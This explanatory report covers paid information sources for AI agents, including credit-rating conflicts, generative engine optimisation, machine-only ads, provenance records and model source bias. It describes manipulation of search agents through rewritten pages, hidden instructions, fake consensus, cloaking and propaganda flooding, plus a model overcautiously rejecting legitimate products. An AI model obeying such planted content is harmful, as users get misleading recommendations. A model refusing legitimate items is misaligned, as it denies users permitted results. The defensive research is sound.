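Credit ratings provide decades of evidence on what happens when the party being rated pays for the rating. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the grade, but the largest agencies charge the borrower, who can usually borrow more cheaply with a better grade.

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once borrowers paid. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. That increase saved the borrower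 roughly $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

General changes in the bond market can't explain the increase, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the borrower, or where the borrower had more to gain from a better rating.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found similar behaviour in more recent loans. They studied contracts in which the interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− could have cost it about $225,000 a year. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a 26% fall from the average. An agency judging only the borrower's risk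 should give little weight to that cost. The agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade their most profitable clients.

S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over the inflated ratings they had given mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to quality. But Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the link between a downgrade's cost and its likelihood weakened afterwards.

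The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem, because they charged higher interest when a downgrade would be more expensive. Much of the extra interest disappeared within a year, by which time less informed investors could buy the loans. The banks also sold the affected loans sooner. Someone who reads only an agent's summary is in a similar position to those investors. The agent may have seen that a car-seat maker sponsored the review, but a parent reading the summary won't know unless the agent mentions it.

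Charging the reader doesn't guarantee better ratings, however. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with three agencies that charge borrowers. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Some investors have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit from generous ratings too. Readers of other sources may also reward a publisher for telling them what they want to hear.

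S&P's ratings were modestly biased. A sponsored car-seat review could be far more biased, because its errors are harder to discover than a borrower's default.

### Pages written for AI systems to cite

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will cite them. It becomes more attractive when payment depends on use, because a citation can then earn money as well as influence readers.

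The evidence that GEO helps a page get found is weak. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and found no technique that reliably helped across platforms and over time. The often-quoted claim that GEO increases visibility by up to 40% comes from an experiment in which the model had already received five pages. Adding quotations to one of them raised its share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. In a later benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area had a significant positive effect. In another test, which included the search stage, rewriting the main text of pages reduced their citations by about 6%.

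Common advice can look effective because successful websites follow it. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that pages with an FAQ section received 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but this advantage disappeared among pages from the same website. Pages whose text closely matched people's questions received more citations, even compared with others on the same site.

Rewriting a page may matter more once a search engine has found it. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) took ten pages for each question and rewrote one without changing its facts. A ranking model then passed five of the ten to the model that wrote the answer. Across five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, an average of 50.32% of answers relied on the rewritten page. The gain from rewriting is smaller than this, since the original page would have supported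 some answers too.

As a defence, they trained the ranking model to place original pages above rewritten ones and gave the answering model written guidance based on earlier successes and failures. Together, these measures reduced use of the rewritten page to 6.20%, with almost no loss in answer quality. A simple warning about manipulated sources reduced it only to 46.98%, and it also led GPT-5.5 to use less of the honest evidence. But their defence penalises a style of writing rather than false claims, so it could also demote an accurate page whose publisher had hired a GEO consultant.

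Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop with eight products in each category. They gave an AI system sales data and let it rewrite one product's description. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model, but the gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments. The shopping models date from 2025, and they saw every product on one page, so the seller didn't first have to make the product appear in search results.

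Older forms of search spam seem much less effective. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested nine AI search tools against 1,000 spam websites that had appeared in Google's results. The tools kept out more than 99.78% of the attacks, mostly because their searches never returned the sites. The researchers chose only sites that had already got past Google, so the result doesn't prove that AI search is safer than Google. The spam test also used older models, such as GPT-4o mini. Two newer techniques aimed at AI search doubled the rate of successful manipulation from the baseline.

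### Advertisements that only machines see

In July 2026, *Time* magazine was selling advertisements aimed at AI agents. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the magazine makes a plain-text copy of each web page for machines and can insert one advertisement, written as questions and answers. Each advertisement carries a "sponsored content" label and the advertiser's name. Ally Bank was among the first buyers. For *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) sent live requests to the site and confirmed that it had a machine-only version containing advertisements.

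Oasy, a start-up in Amsterdam, offers a similar service to other publishers. It detects AI bots and gives them sponsored text that human visitors don't see. Advertisers pay based on the number of bot visits. Perplexity calls this cloaking, which means showing crawlers something different from what people see. In The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026), Oasy's co-founder Choy Travers replies that each advertisement and its disclosure are a single piece of text, so an AI system can't take in one without the other. An AI system can still leave out the disclosure when it writes its answer, and Travers considers that the AI company's responsibility. The Media Copilot runs Oasy on its own site.

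Nobody quoted in these accounts knows how much such advertisements change AI answers. *Time*'s chief operating officer says it is too early to tell, and Travers concedes that measurement is a weak point. *Time*'s technology partner tests the questions from each advertisement on AI search engines, but it can't rule out other causes of an improvement unless it also tests similar brands that didn't advertise.

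Experiments with shopping agents suggest that honestly labelling paid content may reduce its influence. All three models that Allouah and colleagues studied were less likely to choose a product marked "Sponsored" and more likely to choose one marked "Overall Pick". *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) found that agents responded to advertisements but generally preferred text that matched the user's request. If agents discount labelled advertisements, a sponsor has a reason to pay for an endorsement that looks independent.

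Sponsors could also pay the company that runs the assistant. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored e-books substantially more often when an AI assistant actively promoted them than when the books appeared in ordinary search results. However, the share of people who preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar did not fall significantly, so the experiments don't clearly show that the promotion harmed them.

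A dishonest site could give agents different facts from those it shows people, without any label. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) lists a substitute page with different text, products or prices as one form of cloaking. Researchers can look for this by requesting the same page once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, then comparing the replies. A payment gate makes the check harder because the tester may have to pay for the page twice. A seller that requires signed requests also knows who is asking.

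### When both sides pay

Companies pay PR Newswire to distribute their press releases. PR Newswire also takes part in Parallel's Index, so it could earn money from both the company that issued a press release and the reader.

Index is meant to reward unique sources, as Fortune reports, but a new press release may be unique only because no reporter has checked it yet. Suppose a car-seat maker announces that its latest seat passed every safety test, and a newspaper spends a week confirming this. Under the first-publication rule described earlier, the maker would earn all the money for that fact and the newspaper would earn nothing. If the newspaper found that the seat had failed a test, it could earn money for that new fact, but the maker would still earn money for its false claim if an answer used it.

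Press releases still belong in an index for agents, because a manufacturer's recall notice may be the first warning that a seat is dangerous. The agent should treat a release as evidence of what the company says. If a marketplace pays the same rate for press releases as for independent reporting, it makes its customers pay for advocacy.

Publishers with AI licences can also receive money from both AI companies and sellers. When OtterlyAI and PressRanger counted citations to licensed publishers, most were to product recommendations and reviews. Many publishers earn affiliate commissions from such articles. A licence gives a publisher some income that doesn't depend on sales, but the publisher still has an incentive to recommend products that earn it a commission.

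### False agreement and state propaganda

A sponsor can also try to make one claim look like the shared view of several sources. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested this with 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They placed invented material in real search results and checked whether the agent recommended the product or service that the material promoted. The table shows the average for the 13 models.

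| What the search results contained | Agents that made the false recommendation |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| False evidence hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| One page posing as an authoritative institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that appeared to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority and two pages that cited it | 37.2% |

The agents mostly ignored hidden text but often believed sources that seemed to support one another. Adding different sources increased the success rate of the attacks, but repeating the same source did not. These results assume the invented pages already appear in the search results, and getting them there is often harder than misleading the agent.

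Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made the false recommendation, while Gemini 3 Flash made it in 31.4% of cases. Instructions to check sources against one another helped but did not stop every attack. In a smaller test of add-on software for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too cautious and rejected a legitimate product in eight of ten cases that contained no attack. Two GPT models made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

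A sponsor can create this impression without its own website by posting on forums and social media. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions were to user-posted material. In the home-internet study, Reddit alone accounted for 13% of Gemini's citations. Such posts are free to read, and an agent usually can't tell whether someone paid for them.

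Governments have a political reason to fund free sources. The Pravda network, which a French government agency exposed in February 2024, spread pro-Russian propaganda through more than 190 websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, cites investigations that found the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The articles were apparently meant to flood AI training data rather than attract human readers. In a 2025 audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

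The audit focused on narratives that the network promotes, so that figure doesn't measure the share of all news answers that contain Russian propaganda. The audit also predates the current models. TildeOpen's developers responded by removing the network and other websites under EU sanctions from their training data. A blocklist like this is easy to apply, but it works only on sites that someone has already identified, and a network can register new ones.

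### What a payment gate changes

A payment gate charges the reader and pays the spammer, so any deterrent to spam has to come from the checks around the gate. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl requires an account with payment details, and a content marketplace can require a contract with a named company. If a seller invents crash test results, the marketplace knows whom to expel and the buyer may know whom to sue. The marketplace could also use the payment records to warn the agents that bought the false results. An x402 seller may need only a website and a wallet, which gives an agent much less protection.

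Sponsors can also publish their material for free, because they want as many agents as possible to read it. The car-seat maker in the earlier example gains more from influencing parents than the magazine could earn by charging them. A paywall protects an agent from such material only if the agent gives less weight to free sources, but it would then also discount some honest ones, including public safety agencies. If agents preferred paid sources, the maker would also have a reason to place its review in a paid marketplace.

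A paid feed can do more damage than a false web page if agents trust it without checking. Suppose 1,000 parents ask about a car seat. If a false page appears in the search results for 5% of them and convinces the agent 13% of the time, it misleads about seven parents. If every agent relies on the same licensed recall feed without checking it, one false entry misleads all 1,000. For the expected harm to be equal, a false entry in the feed would have to be about 150 times less likely than a false page on the web. A well-run feed may achieve that, but attackers also have much more to gain from getting into it.

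None of the payment rules examined so far depends on whether a claim is true, so they don't discourage false ones. A buyer could withhold payment for false claims, but someone would first have to establish which claims are false.

### Making false claims expensive

The easiest remedy is a reputation system, in which the marketplace records each seller's errors and shows the record to later buyers. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that this isn't enough when a seller's income comes from a few large clients. S&P and Moody's had valuable reputations and still favoured their clients.

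Competition doesn't always help either. Herpfer and Maturana cite research by Becker and Milbourn in which competition from Fitch, another agency that charges borrowers, lowered the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings. They also cite work by Xia suggesting that an agency paid by investors can discipline those paid by borrowers. An agent therefore has reason to compare the car-seat maker's claims with a source that someone else funds, rather than with another review the maker sponsored.

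Refunds would discourage a seller from exaggerating what is behind its paywall, because it would have to return the ten cents. They would do little to stop a sponsor that makes its money by changing agents' decisions and would be willing to give the page away. An agent could also abuse refunds by reading a useful article and then demanding its money back. A neutral party would have to decide which complaints were justified, which could easily cost more than ten cents.

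Deposits can be much larger than the price of a page. Suppose a car-seat maker offers a reviewer $2,000 to invent a good result, and the reviewer loses a deposit if anyone proves the result false. The deposit deters a reviewer who cares only about money if:

deposit > payment for lying ÷ chance of exposure

With a 5% chance of exposure, the deposit would have to be more than $40,000, which few independent reviewers could afford. If a laboratory retested enough seats to raise the chance to 25%, $8,000 would be enough. Deposits therefore work best alongside audits, but the problem returns if the car-seat makers pay the laboratory.

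*Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) proposes a market that combines several of these ideas. In its example, an agent looking for a used car pays the seller £0.25 for a summary of the service history and £1.50 for fuller records. It also pays other companies small fees to check whether an insurer has written off the car or a lender still has a claim on it. The agent puts £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks promising. The seller can leave a crash out of its own records more easily than it can remove one from an insurer's. Reviewers in this market would stake something on their opinions and lose standing and earning power if later events proved them wrong.

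The two researchers call their claims about this market hypotheses and leave the risks of collusion, fake identities and hidden evidence to later work. Their scheme also relies on someone discovering a reviewer's errors, which is much easier in a review of a car's engine than in a review of a child seat's crash safety.

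## What provenance records and paid-source labels can show

A marketplace can punish a publisher for a false claim only if it can trace the claim to that publisher. This requires provenance, a record of who first published the claim, when, and who passed it on to the agent.

Suppose a newspaper reporter obtains a laboratory's results and writes that the buckle on a child car seat opened in one of three crash tests. The newspaper publishes the story at 9:10 am. At 9:40, a wire service reports in a shorter version that the buckle opened in a crash test. A local news site reprints the shorter version, and a content marketplace sells agents access to the reprint. A parent's agent pays two cents for access, tells the parent that the buckle fails in crash tests, and links to the local site.

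Each step could leave a record:

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Use for text in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's timestamp | When the newspaper says it published | Whether the time is right | Common, but often only a date |
| Wire service's signature | Who issued this version, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the claim is true | Apparently rare |
| Content credential on the reprint | Who signed the reprint, and the history they recorded | Any step that nobody recorded | New |
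| Marketplace's licence identifier | Which terms the seller offers | Whether the seller has the right to offer them | Open standards exist, but many contracts are private |
| Agent's payment receipt | That the agent paid | What text arrived, and whether it is true | Routine where agents pay per request |
| Citation in the answer | Which page the assistant showed | Whether the page supports the answer | Standard in AI search |

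All six records could be genuine, although the claim grew stronger twice on its way to the parent.

### Signatures and content credentials

To sign an article, a publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the hash, much as a crawler's operator signs requests, so that anyone can check who issued the text. An agent already gets a weaker assurance when it opens a page over an encrypted connection, which confirms the site's domain. But the agent can't pass that assurance on to anyone else, as it could with a signature attached to the text.

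A content credential combines a signature with a history of the file. The standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to C2PA (2025), checking a credential shows whether the recorded history is intact, not whether it is true. A newspaper could sign a report of an invented crash test, and the credential would still pass the check.

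The history can also have gaps. If someone edits a file without updating its credential, a later publisher can attach a new one, and readers must then rely on the new signer. When the local site signs its reprint this way, the agent learns that the site vouches for the text but not where it came from.

Publishers typically embed credentials in image and video files, which have room for hidden data. Plain text doesn't. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text*, free software from a company that sells signing services, supports the three methods in version 2.4 of the standard:

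- Invisible characters at the end of the text encode the credential.
- A comment or header in the file holds the credential or a link to it, which suits computer code.
- A tag in the head of a web page, the part that browsers don't display, does the same for articles.

Constable and Hadley (2026) raised questions about the invisible characters in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, addressed to the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. They wrote eight days after the date on version 2.3 of the C2PA (2026) specification and made no recommendation. The scheme turns each byte of the credential into one of 256 characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of a symbol. A credential of 5,000 bytes therefore adds 5,000 invisible characters to the text. Encypher says these characters survive copying and pasting.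 A cautious agent may still delete all invisible characters, since this is an easy defence against attackers who hide instructions in them.

No one seems to have counted how many news articles carry a credential. The record with images isn't encouraging, since many publishers, including *The New York Times*, strip metadata from theirs, according to an older edition of C2PA's guidance. C2PA says publishers can also keep credentials in a separate repository, but then the agent has to make another request to check one.

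### False and revised timestamps

Publishers usually report the publication times of their own articles. If the local site gives only a date and a crawler stores it as midnight, the reprint looks older than the original, and the local site receives the newspaper's whole payment under the first-publication rule. In the war-news test by Mobius and colleagues, 3,043 of the 7,553 pages had a stored time of exactly midnight, and another 966 had no time.

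One remedy is to treat everything published on the same day as a tie. The newspaper, the wire service and the local site would split the payment equally, so the two that copied would together get two-thirds. In the war-news test, same-day ties reduced established newsrooms' share by almost three percentage points, whereas assuming that pages with only a date were published at noon instead of midnight hardly changed it.

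Revisions can make a page's timestamp misleading even when nobody cheats. At 2 pm, the newspaper adds to its story that the maker has recalled the seat. If the page still shows 9:10, the newspaper appears to have reported the recall before a rival that published it at noon. If the newspaper changes the time to 2 pm, it appears to have copied the crash test from the wire service. A marketplace therefore needs a time for each claim rather than each page. It could use the time when its own crawler first recorded the claim, which publishers can't falsify, but this favours the large sites that crawlers visit most often.

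A publisher can also send a hash of the article to an independent time-stamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time. Backdating the article would then require the service's help. If the publisher was offline when it signed, C2PA lets other software add the time-stamp later, but a stamp from 11 am proves only that the text existed by then, not that anyone had published it. A dishonest site could stamp two drafts at 8 am that report opposite outcomes, then publish whichever turns out to be right.

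Even accurate timestamps wouldn't show who did the work. Mobius and colleagues point out that two newsrooms may uncover the same fact independently and publish an hour apart, while a copier may publish a minute after the original. Their index records both cases the same way, as two publishers and the order in which they published. The laboratory that crash-tested the car seats appears in the index only if it publishes its own results.

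### Licences and receipts as evidence

A licence identifier is a code or link that points to the terms of use, and it records only what the seller claims to allow. A local news site may have paid a wire service for the right to print a story but not to resell it to AI companies, and the identifier on the site's page wouldn't show this. An agent's operator would have better evidence if the wire service itself signed the permission.

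An x402 receipt likewise proves nothing about the text. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a record from the buyer's side. Ventirozos and Shardlow explain that AP2 is designed to establish that a purchase reflects what the agent's owner wanted. Together, the two records could show that the parent authorised the spending and that the local site received two cents. To prove what the site sold, the agent would also need the site's signature on a hash of the delivered page. A seller that had invented its results then couldn't claim to have sent something else, so a marketplace could confiscate its deposit.

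In the used-car market that Ventirozos and Shardlow imagine, the £1.50 package of records includes hashes of the garage's invoices. They argue that such records are hard to fake. That is true if the garage registered each hash when it did the work, but otherwise a seller can forge an invoice today and produce a valid hash of the forgery.

Receipts can also undercount readings. Resoneo's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), a study by a French search consultancy, describes a test page that showed a new random code each time a program fetched it. One ChatGPT account asked for the page. Twenty-two minutes later, an unrelated account in another country received the same code, and the server had recorded no second visit. ChatGPT had reused its stored copy, even though the page was marked as not to be stored. If the page had charged per request, the publisher would have had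 one receipt for two readings.

Stored copies also complicate corrections. When a copy was more than about half an hour old, ChatGPT still gave it to the next person who asked and fetched a new one for later users. Resoneo saw one copy still in use after 12 days, and a collaborator at the software company Oncrawl saw copies last more than 90 days. If the newspaper retracts its story, an agent could repeat the old version and link to a page that now contradicts it. A citation would be more useful if it showed when the agent's copy was made.

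### What is lost before the answer

Most provenance records never reach the model. Resoneo captured 1,249 ChatGPT answers in July 2026 and found that the model usually worked from a page's title, address and about 200 characters of text. It opened about one page in 80, and none on free accounts. A publisher's signature covers the whole article, so it can't verify a 200-character extract. Some news results reached the model as summaries of around 1,100 characters, in wording that appeared nowhere in the original and that no publisher had signed.

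Opening the page may not help, because ChatGPT stores full pages in Markdown, a simple text format. The conversion would normally discard the head of the page, where a web article's credential belongs. A search service could solve this by checking the credential when it crawls the page and passing the result to the model, but Resoneo found no such result among the fields the model received.

The final record, the citation, is often wrong or incomplete. In tests the Columbia Journalism Review published in 2025, eight AI search tools invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. Contracts with publishers didn't guarantee accurate citations. Mohanadasan's *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources* found that ChatGPT sometimes displayed one source for a claim and hid others that supported it. An answer about lawn mowers linked to one review site, while a second appeared only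 in the data behind the page. A reader who sees one link can't tell whether the agent found independent confirmation or only reprints of the same wire story.

### Whether assistants disclose their partners

An assistant could at least tell the parent that its owner has a contract with the publisher it cites. ChatGPT doesn't appear to do this. OpenAI announces many of its partnerships. When it signed with the publisher of *The Times of India* in September 2026, it promised credit and links but didn't disclose the terms, according to Foundation Inc. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a help page on how sites can appear in ChatGPT's search results, mentions neither partners nor a label for them. A reader who wanted to know about a contract would have to look for the press release. The citation studies described earlier don't report partner labels in Gemini, Perplexity or Claude, but they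 didn't set out to look for them.

OpenAI treats advertisements differently. In OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), the company says it keeps them "clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers".

Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports that, until July 2026, the data ChatGPT sent to a user's browser named the search system behind each result, although the citation cards on screen did not. Mohanadasan thought one of these systems, labrador, was a tier of licensed publishers. According to Search Engine Journal, he withdrew that interpretation on 14 July, after a reader in Italy showed him that labrador also returned results from small Italian sites. Resoneo also found that labrador's results from hundreds of outlets without contracts had the same format, length and freshness as those from OpenAI's partners. OpenAI removed the field naming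 the search system about a week later. Users lost some information about how ChatGPT searches, but the field had never shown which publishers were paid.

Whether a contract affects ranking matters more to users than the fee. In 2024, Nieman Lab cited a report on leaked slides in which OpenAI offered publishers "priority placement". The slides were a sales pitch, so they don't show that any signed contract includes priority placement.

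### What the law requires

Advertising law deals mainly with payments from sellers to whoever promotes their products. The US Federal Trade Commission expects endorsers to disclose any connection to a seller that readers wouldn't anticipate and that could affect their trust in the endorsement. EU consumer law prohibits unlabelled advertising presented as articles, and it requires search services to disclose payments for higher product rankings. If a car-seat maker sponsors a review, the publisher clearly must disclose it, but it is less clear whether an assistant that summarises the review must repeat the disclosure.

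Under a licence, the AI company pays the publisher, so an ordinary link to a licensed newspaper probably needs no advertising label. The link would be harder to classify if the publisher had accepted a lower fee in return for better placement, since the discount is a kind of payment for ranking.

*From Crisis to Renewal* (Böswald, Powell and Calnan, 2026), a policy brief from the European think tank interface, describes no measure that requires an AI assistant to label commercial partners. The brief lists the laws that could apply to Google's AI Overviews. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Google to assess risks to media freedom and pluralism before it launches new features. The EU's AI Act requires summaries of training data, but these don't show where a particular answer came from, and the UK has no equivalent requirement. In January 2026, the UK's competition regulator proposed that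 Google should rank publishers fairly in AI Overviews and credit them sufficiently.

### "Nutrition labels" for answers

In *AI's got news for you*, IPPR objects that AI companies make "invisible editorial choices". It wants to go further than existing law by introducing a standard label for AI news answers, comparable to the nutrition label on food. The label should show where an answer comes from and how it was shaped. Lyall's *AI news should carry ‘nutrition labels’, UK thinktank urges* gives academic research and reporting from established news organisations as examples of the sources it would list. Tobitt adds that users should learn how the assistant selected its sources and get more choice over them.

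IPPR also asks how financial relationships shape answers, but it doesn't say in its announcement that the label should list these relationships. For the parent's question, a label that listed them might read: "One news report, based on a laboratory test. Bought from a local site that reprinted it. No independent confirmation found." The parent would learn more from this than from a link alone, but the assistant could write it only if the earlier records had survived.

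A reasonable objection to a complete label is that it would clutter the answer. In the war-news test, listing every publisher that carried each cited fact or comment would have taken about 240 entries for an average answer, many of them repeats. Marking only commercial partners would be much less intrusive. News made up 8.3% of ChatGPT's citations in June 2026, according to OtterlyAI and PressRanger, and OpenAI's partners received less than a quarter of those, so about two citations in 100 would have needed the mark.

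Labels could also make people trust an answer too much, because an assistant can summarise a good source badly. Böswald and her co-authors say that labelling public service media "guarantees" that the results are trustworthy, but their own brief cites BBC research in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Readers may also interpret a label for paid sources differently, with some taking "licensed" as a sign of quality and others taking it for an advertisement.

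AI companies and publishers can object that their contracts are confidential. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found publicly reported values for only two of 91 deals, though the press has reported a few more. Confidentiality is a good reason to leave prices off a label, but not a good reason to hide a promise of better placement or the existence of a contract that both sides have already announced.

Nobody seems to have published a test of IPPR's labels with users. The nearest evidence is Yang's finding that the quality of the cited outlets had no significant effect on which of two AI answers people preferred. Those answers had ordinary citations, and a clear label might attract more attention. Researchers could test the labels by showing people the same answers with and without them, including some answers that misstate a reputable source. If the labels work, people should open the source more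 often and catch more of the errors. The labels do harm if they merely make people more confident in every answer, including the wrong ones.

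## How language models respond to publisher names, labels and prices

IPPR's labels would help people judge an answer, but the model that writes the answer also reads names and labels. If a search returns ten pages about a car seat, the model has to choose which ones to open, cite and repeat. Several experiments have tested whether changing only a name or a label affects that choice.

### The same story under two names

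Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 small or older models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, pairs of short news stories that reported the same event in different words. They put an outlet's name on each story and asked the models which story better met journalistic standards. They used 20 left-leaning, 20 centrist and 20 right-leaning outlets, and paired each outlet with every other equally often.

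The outlets' win rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 21 for Qwen2.5 7B. If names had no effect, each outlet would win about half of its comparisons and the standard deviation would be near zero. If a model always chose the higher of two names on a fixed ranking of 60, it would be about 29. Names therefore determined many of these choices, but not all. The smallest Llama and Qwen models had weaker preferences, with standard deviations of 11 for Llama and 8 for Qwen.

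When the researchers removed the stories and asked GPT-4.1 Mini only to rank the outlets, the figure rose to 29, which is almost a strict order. Some models' stated rankings also differed from the rankings their choices implied, so asking a model which outlets it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will cite.

Some of the preferences were sensible. When models chose papers for a university seminar, they picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine and in 19% when the papers were about computer vision.

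In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with invented sources and facts, because models may have learned the reputations of real outlets in training. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about a detail such as a fictional person's date of birth, and measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of each answer. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media accounts. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

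Repetition overturned this order. When a social media account's table appeared twice and a government agency's table once, every model moved towards the repeated claim, by an average of 30 percentage points. When the researchers put two accounts' names above a single table, the average shift was six points. The models were therefore responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the second source. Telling them to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

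Chen, Ren and colleagues found the opposite in their attacks on search agents. Repeating one source did not make an attack more effective, but adding a different source did. The results may differ because Schuster and colleagues tested older models, which had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

### Real news with the names swapped

Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, and with the names swapped between articles.

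Showing models the outlets' names changed their choices substantially, and most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Right-leaning articles did better when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. This may partly explain why the live AI search tools described earlier cited so few right-leaning outlets. The name swaps show that names influence the choice separately from the text, but they don't show that the models ranked the outlets wrongly, because outlets differ in accuracy as well as politics and the experiment didn't measure accuracy.

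In another version, the prompt told the model to set aside its preconceptions about news outlets and judge only the quality of the article. This made little difference to the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles, and sometimes increased it.

The cause of the preferences is unclear. The researchers searched ten public collections of training text for documents that mentioned an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high.

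### A favoured name against a better result

Newer models also favour some sources when they search the web themselves. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on finding products, hotels and research papers. A separate model that couldn't see site names checked which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and reran each list in rotated order so that every result appeared once in every position.

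All 12 models favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. Among the most common sites, a model typically chose a favoured site's results 15 percentage points more often than an average site's, and a disfavoured site's results 18 points less often. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the model selected only one of the two:

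| Source of the weaker result | Source of the better result | Model chose the weaker result (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured site | Disfavoured site | 68% |
| Neutral site | Neutral site | 19% |
| Disfavoured site | Favoured site | 2% |

Models might prefer some sites because those sites write clearer listings, so the researchers also changed the site names while keeping the listings the same. Hiding the names weakened the preference. Every model was more likely to select a listing when it carried a favoured site's name than when it carried a disfavoured site's name.

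Song and colleagues found two likely causes of models' preference for certain sites. In a training experiment, models learned to favour sites that more often supplied the better result. Models may also fill gaps in a listing with assumptions about the site. Supplying the missing information reduced the preference, as did a prompt that countered those assumptions. That prompt seems more promising than the general instruction that failed in the news experiment.

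An agent in a market for paid articles normally lacks some information, so a magazine's name may influence it most when it is deciding whether to buy.

### What one remembered sentence changes

In a live product, an agent may cite different outlets for two users because it used different search terms, the index changed or a site blocked a request. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) removed these causes with TRACE, a software package for testing one part of an agent at a time.

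In 3,000 runs, Hagar asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers and one that contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory. In most runs, the agent also received a short memory about the user, in a message hidden from the user. Hagar compared each of these runs with one that had the same model, question and article order but no memory. Because the articles were identical, a consistent difference in citations had to come from the model's response to the memory.

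Adding a memory that the user liked to read a particular publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three citations by an average of 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and 39 for right-leaning ones. The last column of the table shows the effect of a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media.

| Model | Left-leaning publisher | Centrist publisher | Right-leaning publisher | Answers citing the misinformation article, without and with the distrust memory |
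|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +12 | +22 | +18 | 24% → 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +14 | +24 | +24 | 26% → 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +40 | +30 | +34 | 6% → 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | +48 | +26 | +50 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +38 | +52 | +54 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +46 | +42 | +54 | 0% → 0% |

Without a memory naming a preferred publisher, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, so adding the memory mostly moved that publisher higher up the answer. The GPT models cited about three, and the memory often led them to cite a publisher they would otherwise have left out. When the memory named a right-leaning publisher, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers with that publisher among the first three citations rose from 24% to 78%.

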